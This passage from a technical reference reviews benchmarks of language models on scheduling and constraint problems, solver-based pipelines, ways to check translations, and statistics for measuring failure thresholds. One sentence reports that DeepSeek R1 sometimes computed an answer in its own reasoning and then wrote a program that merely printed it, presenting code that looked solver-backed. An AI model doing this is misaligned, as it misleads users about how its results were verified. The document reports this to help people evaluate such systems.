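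The Claude models probably ran without extended reasoning too. Docker, a software company, notes in its documentation that Anthropic requires a temperature of 1 when extended thinking is on. Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of the 262 job shops in *SCHEDBench*, but it solved 80 percent of 20 job shops in *ConstraintBench*, where Tso and colleagues turned extended thinking on. The two benchmarks use different instances, so the settings may not explain the whole gap, but Opus 4.6's score of 8.9 percent in *SCHEDBench* is a poor guide to how well it performs with extended thinking.

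The scores show what a user gets by sending these models a scheduling problem with default settings and asking only for the answer. They don't rank the models by ability.

### Two broader tests

Tso and colleagues let models reason at much greater length, up to 55,000 tokens for most of them. An AI agent wrote business scenarios in ten areas, from shift scheduling to investment portfolios, and the commercial solver Gurobi found a solution to each and proved it optimal. GPT-5.2-pro met every constraint most often, on 65.0 percent of the 200 tasks, but only 30.5 percent of its answers both met every constraint and came within 0.1 percent of the optimum.

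The six models did fairly well at shift scheduling, averaging 70.8 percent. Of their valid shift plans, 60 percent were within 0.1 percent of the optimum. The invalid plans often broke rules about fatigue or rest between shifts.

The models did worst on crew assignment, which divides hours of work among qualified staff, producing one valid plan in 120 attempts. Tso and colleagues list this problem as having only continuous quantities (a worker can do any fraction of an hour) and linear constraints. That makes it a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, so the models scored lowest on a problem that is not even NP-hard. Their plans contained 38 different types of mistake, including too few hours on a task and an uneven workload. Tso and colleagues take this variety as a sign that the models did not reliably understand the problem.

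In bin packing, most violations were references to bins that were not in the prompt, similar to the invented edges in graph colouring. One example is "b2-1", where the prompt may have had a bin called b2. A model could write this if it treated b2 as a type of bin with several copies, so some of the violations may have come from misread labels.

Results for facility location, the problem of choosing where to open warehouses, were the reverse of those for crew assignment. The plans were valid 85 percent of the time, but none of the 102 valid plans was within 0.1 percent of the optimum, and half cost over 9.4 percent more than the optimum. Tso and colleagues suggest that the models used sensible rules of thumb, such as opening cheap sites and assigning nearby customers to them. Their formula also lets the solver split a customer between several sites, while their sample prompt says that exactly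 one site must serve each customer. If the other prompts say the same, the solver had an option that the models lacked, which may explain some of the extra cost.

The models did not reliably report the cost or profit of their plans, even when the plans were valid. Each model got this figure wrong on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. GPT-5.2-pro once gave a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value.

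*ConstraintBench* has only 20 tasks in each area, too few to show how difficulty grows with size. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World*, covered this better with NLCO, a benchmark of 43 kinds of problem in three sizes, with 50 instances of each. They made small instances from larger ones in standard libraries, for example by picking 20 places from a map of 200, and had a language model write everyday scenarios around them.

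Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open model, gave valid answers to 95.3 percent of the small instances and 79.7 percent of the large ones. The share that matched the solver's best answer fell much further, from 80.1 to 36.3 percent. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of valid answers fell from 93.4 to 78.5 percent, and the share that matched the solver's best fell from 72.1 to 31.1 percent. Both models wrote about 50 percent more on the large instances but still did worse. Across the whole test, Jiang and colleagues found that choosing sets of items was relatively easy, while models failed more often on networks and on goals that depend on the single worst value, such as finishing the last job as early as possible.

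| | *SCHEDBench* | *ConstraintBench* | NLCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Job shops, projects, rosters, timetables | Ten business areas | 43 optimisation problems |
| Instances | 1,132 | 200 | 6,450 |
| Origin | Standard libraries | Scenarios written by an AI agent | Small samples from standard libraries |
| Valid answers | 55.9% (GPT-5.5) | 65.0% (GPT-5.2-pro) | 95.3% small, 79.7% large (Qwen3-235B-Instruct) |
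| Best or nearly best answers | Not reported as a share | 30.5% (GPT-5.2-pro) | 80.1% small, 36.3% large (Qwen3-235B-Instruct) |

NLCO's instances are deliberately small, while a *SCHEDBench* project can have 120 activities and a job shop can have 100 jobs on 100 machines. An open model's 95.3 percent on NLCO therefore doesn't show that it schedules better than GPT-5.5.

In all three tests, models produced many more valid answers than optimal ones. Tso and colleagues call feasibility the main bottleneck, because valid plans reached 89 to 96 percent of the optimal value on average. Their explanation fits their crew and project tasks, but not facility location, where valid plans were common but none were optimal. It also doesn't fit the job shops in *SCHEDBench* if GPT-5.5 did run most of them one step at a time.

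### Newer models

The newest model in these tests, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026 and is already several months old. It also led a test of related problems outside scheduling, *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used generated mathematical constraint problems and checked the answers with solvers. GPT-5.5 scored 87.6 percent on the easier set and 66.9 percent on the harder one, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.5 percent. The 66.9 percent partly reflects the difficulty Pati and colleagues chose, since their generator can make harder problems as models improve.

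There appear to be no published *SCHEDBench* results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Repeating the test with default settings would probably give quite different results, because leading models now reason by default. OpenAI does not let developers turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the same restriction for that model. Scores as low as GPT-5.4's 3.7 percent may therefore disappear even if models schedule no better at a given level of effort.

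## Models that write for a solver instead of solving

Sharma and Sharma forbade tools and code in their main test, and GPT-5.4 produced no valid job-shop schedule. In a smaller trial, they had the model write a program that called a solver, and this produced valid schedules for all 100 job shops. In such a system, the language model can read the request while a conventional program searches for a plan or checks it. Any guarantee the program gives about the plan covers only the rules that the language model passed on correctly.

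### Three ways to divide the work

The language model can translate the request into a formal model and leave the search to a solver. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, built such a system for travel planning. The language model first writes a list of steps in plain English, in nine groups covering matters such as destinations, dates and transport. It then turns each step into code. A five-day trip to two cities, for example, takes three journeys, the first on the first day and the last on the fifth. If $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ are the days of the journeys, counted from 0, the code states that

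$$t_1 = 0, \quad t_3 = 4, \quad t_1 < t_2 < t_3.$$

An SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to handle arithmetic, looks for values that satisfy all such conditions together. If no such values exist, it returns a set of conditions that conflict, and the language model suggests a change, such as a higher budget.

In LLM-Modulo, a framework that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the language model writes the plan itself. Separate programs check the plan and return the errors, and the model tries again until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

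The language model can also write its own search program, which produces the plans. Usually the system runs many versions of the program on sample instances and has the model improve the best ones.

| The language model writes | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A formal model for a solver | A returned plan satisfies every rule in the formal model, and "impossible" means that no plan does | The formal model matches the request, and the solver finishes in time |
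| A plan for a verifier | An accepted plan satisfies every rule that the verifier checks | The verifier covers every real rule; even then, the loop may never find a plan, and running out of attempts does not prove that none exists |
| A search program | None for the program alone | A separate verifier has to check each plan |

### Travel planning from 2024 to 2026

*TravelPlanner*, a 2024 benchmark, asks for itineraries within the United States. According to *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), the trips range from three days in one city to seven days in three. A plan has to respect the budget and requests such as the type of room, along with commonsense rules such as varying the meals. The final pass rate is the share of requests for which the plan satisfies everything. Hao and colleagues give these rates for the systems of the time:

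| System | Language model | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model looks up information with tools, then plans | GPT-4 | 0.6% |
| Model receives all the information and plans directly | GPT-4 | 4.4% |
| Model receives all the information and plans directly | o1-preview | 10.0% |
| LLM-Modulo | GPT-4 Turbo | 20% |
| LLM-Modulo | o1-preview | 65% |
| Translation for an SMT solver | Claude 3 Opus | 93.3% |

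The LLM-Modulo scores don't show how much the error messages helped, because repeated attempts alone can also raise a score. If a model had a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each of ten independent attempts, it would succeed at least once 65 percent of the time, and a verifier could pick out the correct solution. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

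The translation system produced a valid plan for 93.9 percent of the 1,000 requests in the test set. It delivered a plan for 954 requests, but 15 of those plans broke a rule. The solver returns only plans that satisfy its formal model, so these errors most likely arose in the translation. The solver exceeded its limit of 30 minutes per request on 1.3 percent of the requests.

The high score depended on three worked examples that Hao and colleagues wrote, each showing a request and its steps, and on code they added for almost every kind of step. When they had GPT-4o reword these prompts, GPT-4's pass rate was 86.7 percent, compared with 93.3 percent for the original wording. They also tried four other kinds of problem, using a prompt that contained one travel example and a short description of the new task. GPT-4o's programs found an optimal solution in all 25 travelling-salesman scenarios,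 but in only 72 percent of the warehouse scenarios.

The system also suggested alternatives when no valid trip existed. For 39 impossible holiday requests, it reached a feasible alternative acceptable to simulated users 81.6 percent of the time, within 20 rounds of suggestions. Without the solver, the figure was 25.2 percent, but that version had only one round.

Systems without a formal solver have since reached similar scores. *TriFlow* (2025), which uses GPT-4o in a staged process with up to eight rounds of refinement, reports a pass rate of 91.1 percent on the 180 validation requests and 80 percent on the hard ones. Refinement helped less in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), where it raised the pass rate from 25 to 35 percent in one setting and from 20 to 45 percent in another.

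Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, object that solver-based methods need precise and complete constraints. Their system plans transport, meals, sights and lodging separately, then checks shared limits such as the budget. If a combination fails, the system records it and generates new proposals. They report a gain of 6.67 percent over the previous best methods on *TravelPlanner*. But their system also first uses a language model to extract the constraints from the request, so it can miss a rule at that step, as can methods that use a model to translate the request for a solver.

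There appears to be no published direct score on *TravelPlanner* for a leading 2026 model. *TREK* (2026), a newer travel benchmark, still cites the original 0.6 percent for *TravelPlanner*. *TREK* judges plans with a program instead of a language model and labels impossible requests by cause, such as the route or the budget.

### When translation does worse than direct solving

In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) found that translating problems into code often led to lower accuracy than solving them directly. They tested six models on 100 problems of each of four kinds: finding a meeting time, planning a route through cities, meeting friends around a city, and logic grids. Each model either solved the problem directly, wrote a general Python program, or wrote code for the solver Z3. If a program crashed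 or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

Direct solving did better in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task, according to the abstract (the counts in the body add up to 16). With the four reasoning models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, it did better in 12 of 16. Code for Z3 also did worse than ordinary Python in 15 of 24 combinations, although Z3 is built for such problems. Amonkar and colleagues note that models have seen far more Python than Z3 code in training.

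This is consistent with the travel result. Reasoning models could already solve many of these problems directly, so translation could help only a little, whereas GPT-4 solved almost no *TravelPlanner* requests. Amonkar and colleagues also gave the models an example of the output format but no example of a translation. Together, the two studies suggest that translation helps most when direct solving is weak and someone has prepared the translation carefully.

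Accuracy fell sharply on problems with more constraints, even when models translated them for a solver. In 10 of 12 combinations, Python programs succeeded less than half as often on the fifth of the problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. Translation should cope better than direct solving with larger problems, because the formal model grows with the number of rules while the search can grow exponentially. As with long lists of moves, small error rates could explain much of the drop. At 99 percent accuracy per rule, a model would get all of 50 rules right only about 61 percent of the time.

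Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 outputs by hand and found that most errors of meaning were wrongly defined constraints, which accounted for 95 percent of such errors for Qwen3. One program treated a start time as an end time, and another used 9:16 where the request had 9:18. A solver cannot detect these mistakes because the wrong constraints are still valid code.

R1 sometimes worked out an answer in its own reasoning, then wrote a program that printed it without calling a solver. A user would see code and output but have no guarantee that the answer was correct. Changing one number in the input would reveal this, because the output would stay the same.

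### Solver code for standard scheduling problems

The *SCHEDBench* trial tested nine models on 470 instances in their most varied wording. Each model wrote code, and a separate program ran it and checked the resulting schedule. The table shows feasibility rates for direct answers and for solver code on the same instances.

| Model | All 470: direct → code | Job shops: direct → code | INRC rosters: direct → code |
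|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% → 39.6% | 0% → 100% | 56.5% → 44.9% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 32.1% → 27.5% | 24% → 51% | 65.2% → 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.2% → 27.0% | 0% → 96% | 66.7% → 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 8.9% → 20.6% | 0% → 43% | 59.4% → 65.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-122B | 23.6% → 19.4% | 2% → 61% | 58.0% → 18.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 34.7% → 14.6% | 52% → 53% | 63.8% → 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.9% → 6.0% | 0% → 6% | 69.6% → 26.1% |
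| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.6% → 1.3% | 0% → 2% | 63.8% → 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.2% → 0.6% | 0% → 2% | 63.8% → 1.4% |

The average rose only from 16.5 to 17.4 percent, because three models improved and six got worse. Every model did better on job-shop problems, and all but one did worse on the INRC rosters. On the other roster collection, NSPLib, the three Qwen models fell from about 60 percent to 10 percent or less.

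A likely reason is the variety of rules. Sharma and Sharma's templates use three categories of statement for job shops, 15 for NSPLib rosters and 21 for INRC rosters. A program written for one job shop works for any other once the numbers are changed, but a roster program has to encode many different rules correctly. The results on single-mode projects also suggest that the main problem was translation or coding. GPT-5.4's programs produced valid schedules for only 13 percent of these projects, even though finding one requires no search.

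The valid schedules from GPT-5.4's programs had a median optimality gap of 3.2 percent, compared with 433.5 percent for its valid direct answers, although the two sets cover different instances.

Sharma and Sharma call the trial exploratory and mark the Qwen results with an unexplained asterisk. The trial did not include GPT-5.5, so it cannot show whether a solver would help the strongest model. GPT-5.5's direct answers were valid on 61.5 percent of the same instances, well above the best result with code.

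### Programs that search on their own

A language model that writes a search program can spend hours improving it and then run it on many instances. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 36 optimisation problems, including job shops, crew scheduling and vehicle routing. The systems wrote up to 64 programs per problem, scored them on sample instances and submitted the best. The submitted program had 10 seconds for each test instance. An answer scored 1 if it matched the best known solution, less if it was worse, and 0 if it was invalid or late.

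The best system used OpenAI's o3-mini in FunSearch, an evolutionary process that keeps good programs and has the model build on them. It averaged 0.842, while conventional solvers that the researchers selected and tuned averaged 0.797. The best single attempt without FunSearch, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.651.

The ranking reversed for reliability. FunSearch's programs gave valid answers on every test instance for 18 of the 36 problems, while the most reliable systems did so for 20 and the conventional solvers for 22. Some systems failed mostly by timing out, others by breaking constraints. Sun and colleagues used models from 2025, and newer ones may write more dependable programs. Even so, a system with a higher average score can produce more invalid plans.

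Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch at Airbus tried a similar evolutionary method on project scheduling with limits on how long one job may lag behind another, where finding any valid schedule is hard. The evolved programs solved more than half of the small instances used to develop them, but none of the larger ones. When the researchers made the lag limits optional, with a penalty for breaking them, the language model wrote a basic local search that usually found no valid schedule. When the model could choose and configure any solver, it chose CP-SAT, a constraint-programming solver the researchers already used, and the result was no better than their existing version.

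Results were better where valid solutions are easy to find. Bin packing with conflicts involves packing items into as few bins as possible while keeping certain items apart. An evolved program came within 0.4 percent of the best results on average and took less than a hundredth of a second per instance. Two basic CP-SAT models failed on 26 of the 33 instances. Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch describe the winning program as close to methods that specialists already know, and say that models in general often reproduce classical routines.

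An evolved program can also help a solver. On the 50 largest instances of a multi-mode project library, the evolved program's schedules had an average excess cost of 28 percent. The excess was 13.5 percent for a basic CP-SAT setup alone and 4.5 percent for the two combined. The best CP-SAT setup had an excess of less than 1 percent without the evolved program. Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch call their work preliminary, but their results give little reason to replace a good solver for tightly constrained projects.

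### A correct answer to the wrong problem

In the two-rack move from the start of this reference, the convoy is out of service in minutes 41–88 and 169–203. Suppose a language model translates every rule correctly except that it leaves out the first closure. The solver then returns this plan:

| Job | Rack 2 | Rack 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0–26 | 0–27 |
| Unrack | 26–46 | 46–86 |
| Transport | 46–104 | 104–137 |
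| Install | 104–145 | 145–190 |
| Test | 145–179 | 190–222 |

The plan takes 222 minutes, and the solver can prove that no shorter one satisfies the rules it received. But rack 2 would reach the loading dock at minute 46 and have to wait until minute 88 for the convoy. Rack 1 would then miss the convoy's next period of service, and the move would end at minute 313 at the earliest, 91 minutes later than planned.

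A verifier built from the same translation would approve the plan, because that verifier would be missing the closure too. Rerunning the solver or using a better one would not fix this. A verifier written separately, using the original rules, would reject the plan.

If the language model reverses the rule instead, the convoy runs only in minutes 41–88 and 169–203. Rack 2's trip takes 58 minutes, but those periods last only 47 and 34. The solver correctly reports that this version has no solution, and the company might cancel a feasible move. This error is easier to notice than a missing rule, since the solver can list the conflicting conditions and a dispatcher might recognise that the convoy's hours are wrong. When a rule is missing, there is no such warning, and the plan may look better than the correct one.

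Some rules are missing from the formal model because nobody states them. In *Trip+* (2026), valid itineraries by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored at least 0.95 each on dates, hotels, party size and budget, but 99 percent of them had pacing problems, such as overfull days or too little rest. An experienced planner might consider such limits obvious and leave them out of the request.

### Checking the translation

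A user could have two models translate the request separately, then test each model's plan against the other's rules. In the rack example, the 222-minute plan would fail against a second translation that included both closures. If each translation independently missed a given rule 5 percent of the time, both would miss it 0.25 percent of the time. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because both models can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Using models from different developers may help, since Lu and colleagues found that models from other families were more useful for checking answers.

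Test cases can reveal missing rules without a second model. For example, a planner can write a plan that breaks only the convoy closure and check that the formal model rejects it. Each rule needs at least one plan that breaks it alone, because a formal model that is missing one rule can still reject a plan that breaks several. The planner can also test plans known to be valid. If the formal model rejects last month's working roster, one of its rules is wrong or too strict. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the formal model is correct, however. The programs in *CO-Bench* had all been tried on sample instances, and many still failed on new ones.

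A person could also read the formal model in ordinary language, which a fixed template should generate from the code, for example "Convoy out of service: 169–203". If the language model writes the summary instead, it may restate the original request correctly even though the code is wrong. The accurate template-written prompts in *SCHEDBench* suggest that templates can preserve meaning, but they don't show how often a busy dispatcher would notice a missing line.

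None of these experiments measured how many translation errors such checks catch. The closest evidence comes from Hao and colleagues, who had the language model first fill in a fixed form with the trip's details. GPT-4's pass rate on the 1,000 test requests rose from 90.2 to 97.0 percent. The form listed the details the model should look for, and a person could read it before the solver ran.

### What tool-free results mean for systems that run code

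Many assistants can now run code, so a low score for direct answers may understate what they can do. GPT-5.4's score of zero on job-shop scheduling problems is an extreme example, and its default settings may also have contributed to that score.

Other weaknesses remain when models write code for a solver. All nine models in the solver-code trial failed on every university timetable, as they had when answering directly. A model that invents a clash between two exams, just as models invented edges in graph colouring, can write that clash into the solver's rules. Tool-free results therefore best predict a deployed system's performance when they separate misread rules from failed searches. They also apply directly whenever the system answers without running code.

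There is little evidence on whether models choose a solver unprompted. In *CO-Bench*, Sun and colleagues counted how often one of their systems, based on o3-mini, used an existing solver in its programs. The share rose over the 64 rounds to 25 percent, or 9 of the 36 problems. The system used only three general-purpose packages and did not pick specialised solvers such as LKH, which the researchers had chosen for the travelling salesman problem. Its task was already to write a program, so the study did not test whether an assistant that receives a roster request in a chat would decide to write one.

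## How a failure threshold should be measured

A *failure threshold* is the difficulty level beyond which a model's success rate falls below a required rate. A hospital that wants to give a model rosters with 80 rules needs to know whether 80 is below that level. The answer depends on several decisions the tester makes before running the model. The same decisions apply whether the model writes plans directly or writes code for a solver, as long as a separate verifier checks the plans.

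### The required success rate

The required rate should come from what a failure costs. Suppose a valid plan saves an amount $B$ and an invalid one costs an amount $C$. If the model's plans are valid with probability $p$, using it pays off on average when $pB > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

In an invented example, a valid roster saves $60 of a planner's time. If an invalid roster goes unnoticed and costs $6,000 in emergency staffing, the model needs a success rate of at least 99 percent to break even. If a verifier catches the invalid roster and the planner loses only $15 of time, 20 percent is enough. Jain and Wetter's limit of 70 percent would be far too low in the first case and higher than necessary in the second.

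METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, similarly says that some tasks where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to detect are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98 percent (METR, 2026). The formula averages over many plans, so it does not suit cases where even one failure would be unacceptable.

### Four kinds of difficulty

A longer list of rules often comes with more jobs, more text and a harder search, as it did in *R-ConstraintBench*. To find out which of these lowers the success rate, a tester has to vary them separately:

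| What to vary | How to vary it | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Add jobs | Rules per job, solver effort |
| Prompt length | Add redundant rules or irrelevant notes | The set of valid schedules |
| Constraint density | Add rules that exclude some schedules | Jobs, prompt length |
| Solver effort | Generate many similar projects and pick those with the fewest and the most solver conflicts | Jobs, rules, prompt length |

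Redundant rules add text without excluding any schedule, so a tester can use them to make a prompt with few real constraints as long as one with many. Verma's ladder and expander formulas show that two sets of instances can have nearly the same density but require very different amounts of work from a solver.

Errors in the measure of difficulty also distort the threshold. METR rates its tasks, which mostly involve software, by how long skilled people take to complete them. In a review of its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Some hard tasks are therefore rated as easy, so success seems to decline more gradually with difficulty than it does. This generally makes the estimated threshold for 80 percent success too low.

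A count of rules is exact, but it can mislead if many rules are redundant. Two projects could each have 75 rules, with 39 that matter in one and 70 in the other. It is better to remove redundant rules before counting, except when testing the effect of prompt length.

### Impossible instances and missing answers

A test also needs impossible instances, and the best of them closely resemble solvable ones, as in Zhang and colleagues' pairs of formulas. For example, the two-rack move has a valid schedule if the deadline for installing rack 2 is minute 187 but none if it is minute 186, a one-digit change to the prompt.

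The model can respond in three ways, and each means something different for the two kinds of instance:

| Response | Solvable instance | Impossible instance |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | Valid or invalid, as the verifier determines | Always invalid |
| "Impossible" | Wrong, and may stop a feasible project | Right |
| No usable answer | Abstention | Abstention |

The results for solvable and impossible instances should stay separate, so that a model can't score well just by always returning a plan.

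Abstentions should also be counted separately from wrong answers. Verma scored a missing verdict as wrong, which is reasonable for measuring how often a model delivers a correct answer. Under that rule, Mistral Large 3 scored only 38 percent on satisfiable random formulas, but it gave no usable verdict on 58 percent of them and was right on about nine in ten of the rest. The distinction matters because a planner may act on a wrong answer but knows to do the work another way when there is no answer. Results should therefore include both the share of problems answered and the share of those answers that are right.

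### More instances or more repeats

Running the same instance several times shows whether the model solves it reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore have a success rate near 50 percent across a set of tasks even though it always solves or always fails many of them.

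Repeats are a poor substitute for new instances. With $N$ instances and $k$ runs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nk},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between instances and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same instance. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third. Then $\sigma_b^2$ is about 0.167 and $\sigma_w^2$ about 0.083. Running each task six times instead of once would reduce the variance by only 28 percent. Testing six times as many tasks, once each, would reduce it by 83 percent.

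Some repeats are still necessary, and they should include different wordings as well as new samples of the same wording. In *SCHEDBench*, reordering the rules alone changed some models' results. A tester could run each instance in three versions with different names and rule orders, then repeat one version several times to see how much the results vary when the wording stays the same. The share of instances that the model solves in every version is worth reporting alongside the average, because a dispatcher writes a request only one way and doesn't know whether the model handles that wording well.

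### Reasoning budget

A failure threshold depends on both the model and its settings, so test reports should state the reasoning effort, the token limit and any time limit. GPT-5.4's very low score in *SCHEDBench* was probably due largely to a default setting that turned reasoning off.

Studies should separately count answers cut off by a token limit, and the model provider's labels may not identify them. Verma planned to use a label that the provider returns when a model reaches its token limit. In one run with Nemotron 3 Ultra, none of the 171 answers had this label, although some had used every token allowed. Verma instead counted the answers that had used at least 95 percent of the limit and found 45.

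Counting answers cut off by the token limit as failures gives the success rate that a user with the same limit would get. Leaving them out probably overstates the rate, because a model is more likely to run out of tokens on instances that are hard for it. Comparing the two rates shows how much the limit could affect the result. Rerunning the same instances with a larger limit measures its actual effect.

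METR examined how the token limit affected results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and plotted the results at smaller allowances, counting unfinished attempts as failures. The gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest, so a limit above 32 million would probably not have changed the result much.

### Fitting a curve

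*R-ConstraintBench* takes the first level with a poor result as the breakpoint, which makes the breakpoint largely a matter of luck. A curve uses the results from all levels. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which gives the chance of success at difficulty $x$ as

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,b(x-x_{50})}}.$$

Here $x_{50}$ is the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time, and $b$ determines how steeply success falls. Solving for $x$ gives the threshold for any required rate $p$:

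$$x_p = x_{50} - \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In an invented example, a model has its 50 percent point at 120 constraints and a slope of 0.05 per constraint. Its success rate is at least 90 percent up to about 76 constraints, and at least 99 percent only up to about 28. It never reaches 99.9 percent, because even at zero constraints it is only 99.75 percent.

The slope strongly affects the threshold at high reliability. With the 50 percent point at 120 constraints, the 99 percent threshold would be 5 constraints if the slope were 0.04 and 43 if it were 0.06.

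METR found the same kind of gap in a real model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. METR estimated the 50 percent horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It estimated the 80 percent horizon at about 30 minutes, with an interval from 9 to 80 minutes.

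METR fits the logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, so the horizon for a required rate $p$ is

$$h_p = h_{50}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the slope. Extending the curve through those two horizons to 99 percent success would give a task of about 36 seconds. METR does not report such a figure, because it has too few tasks to measure one.

The shape of the curve is itself an assumption. All three curves below pass through 50 percent at 120 constraints, but they give very different answers to someone who needs 99 percent:

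| Invented curve | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 0.05 per constraint | 76 | 28 |
| Logistic in the logarithm of the number of constraints, $\beta = 2$ | 40 | 12 |
| Independent errors, 99.4% accuracy per constraint | 18 | 1 |

Mistakes on easy tasks can distort a logistic curve even at its midpoint. METR changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success in Claude Opus 4.6's results. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The curve fell more steeply because it no longer had to fit a few surprising failures on easy tasks.

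Gaps at the other end of the range also distort the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Showing the raw success rates beside the curve would reveal such a mismatch.

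The uncertainty interval should reflect how the instances were chosen. METR calculates its intervals with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results and refits the curve each time. Each sample draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. A scheduling test could do the same with project types, projects and wordings.

Even a careful interval depends on the assumed shape of the curve, so the curve is best used to estimate roughly where the threshold lies. The tester should then run many new instances near that estimate. In the invented example, the tester would run projects with about 28 constraints and check whether 99 percent of the plans are valid.

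### How many trials are enough

If a model fails each trial with probability $f$, its chance of completing $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. A model that fails 26 percent of the time will complete ten trials without a failure about 5 percent of the time, so ten such trials show only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent at the same confidence takes 299 trials without a failure.

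| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A good model can easily fail such a test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A tester who expects an occasional failure should plan for more trials from the start, because adding trials until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

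The trials must also be independent. Running 30 projects ten times each gives 300 results, but if the model either always solves a project or always fails on it, the 300 results amount to only 30 trials. Even if the model never failed, the failure rate across projects could still be as high as 9.5 percent. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths.

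Mistakes in the test must be much rarer than the failures it is meant to detect. If 2 percent of the instances are broken or have mislabelled answers, a perfect model scores 98 percent and appears to fall short of 99. In the test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, removing seven problematic tasks raised the 50 percent horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A scheduling test could have a similar problem if the prompt leaves unclear whether a job occupies its finishing day.

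Standard error bars are unreliable for tests of this size. If the model solves ten instances out of ten, the usual formula, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives an error of zero, even though ten successes don't prove that the model would solve every instance. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars from methods of this kind are usually much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred instances.

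The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is just as easy to use as a simple bootstrap interval and more reliable on small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares how often different intervals contain the true value. For pass-or-fail scores with 15 instances, the Wilson interval did so 96 percent of the time, compared with only 69 percent for the bootstrap interval. On data from real evaluations, the figures were 96 and 86 percent. For a model that solves seven instances out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 40 to 89 percent, which is too wide to show whether the model meets even a 70 percent requirement.

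### Whether a sharp threshold exists

A plan counts as invalid if it breaks even one rule. As with Tower of Hanoi, this all-or-nothing scoring can make performance appear to collapse even though the model makes small mistakes at a constant rate and satisfies the same share of rules on average.

Researchers have debated whether sudden changes in what models can do are real or result from how tests score them. Verma cites a well-known paper in this debate, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), as an example of re-examining an apparent boundary by changing the measurement before changing the model. A scheduling test can do this by scoring each plan both as valid or invalid and by the share of rules it satisfies. If that share stays constant as projects grow, larger plans may fail only because they offer more chances for a mistake.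 If the share falls, the model is also getting worse at individual rules.

Scoring can't explain all the declines in published tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more errors per move on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles than on small ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more errors per cell on large logic grids. These results suggest that larger problems were also harder in some other way, but not that the models' ability vanished at a particular size. A limit on answer length can also cause a real, abrupt drop in performance, as it did for the 13-disc puzzle.

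All-or-nothing scoring is also the right measure for someone who has to carry out the plan, since one broken rule can make it unusable. For this user, the threshold is the point where the success rate falls below the rate they require, whether the drop is sudden or gradual.

### How long a threshold stays valid

A new model can make a threshold out of date within months. In January 2026, METR wrote that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. METR measured this mainly on software tasks, and nobody has shown that scheduling improves at the same pace. If it did, the 50 percent threshold for the best models would double about every three and a half months.

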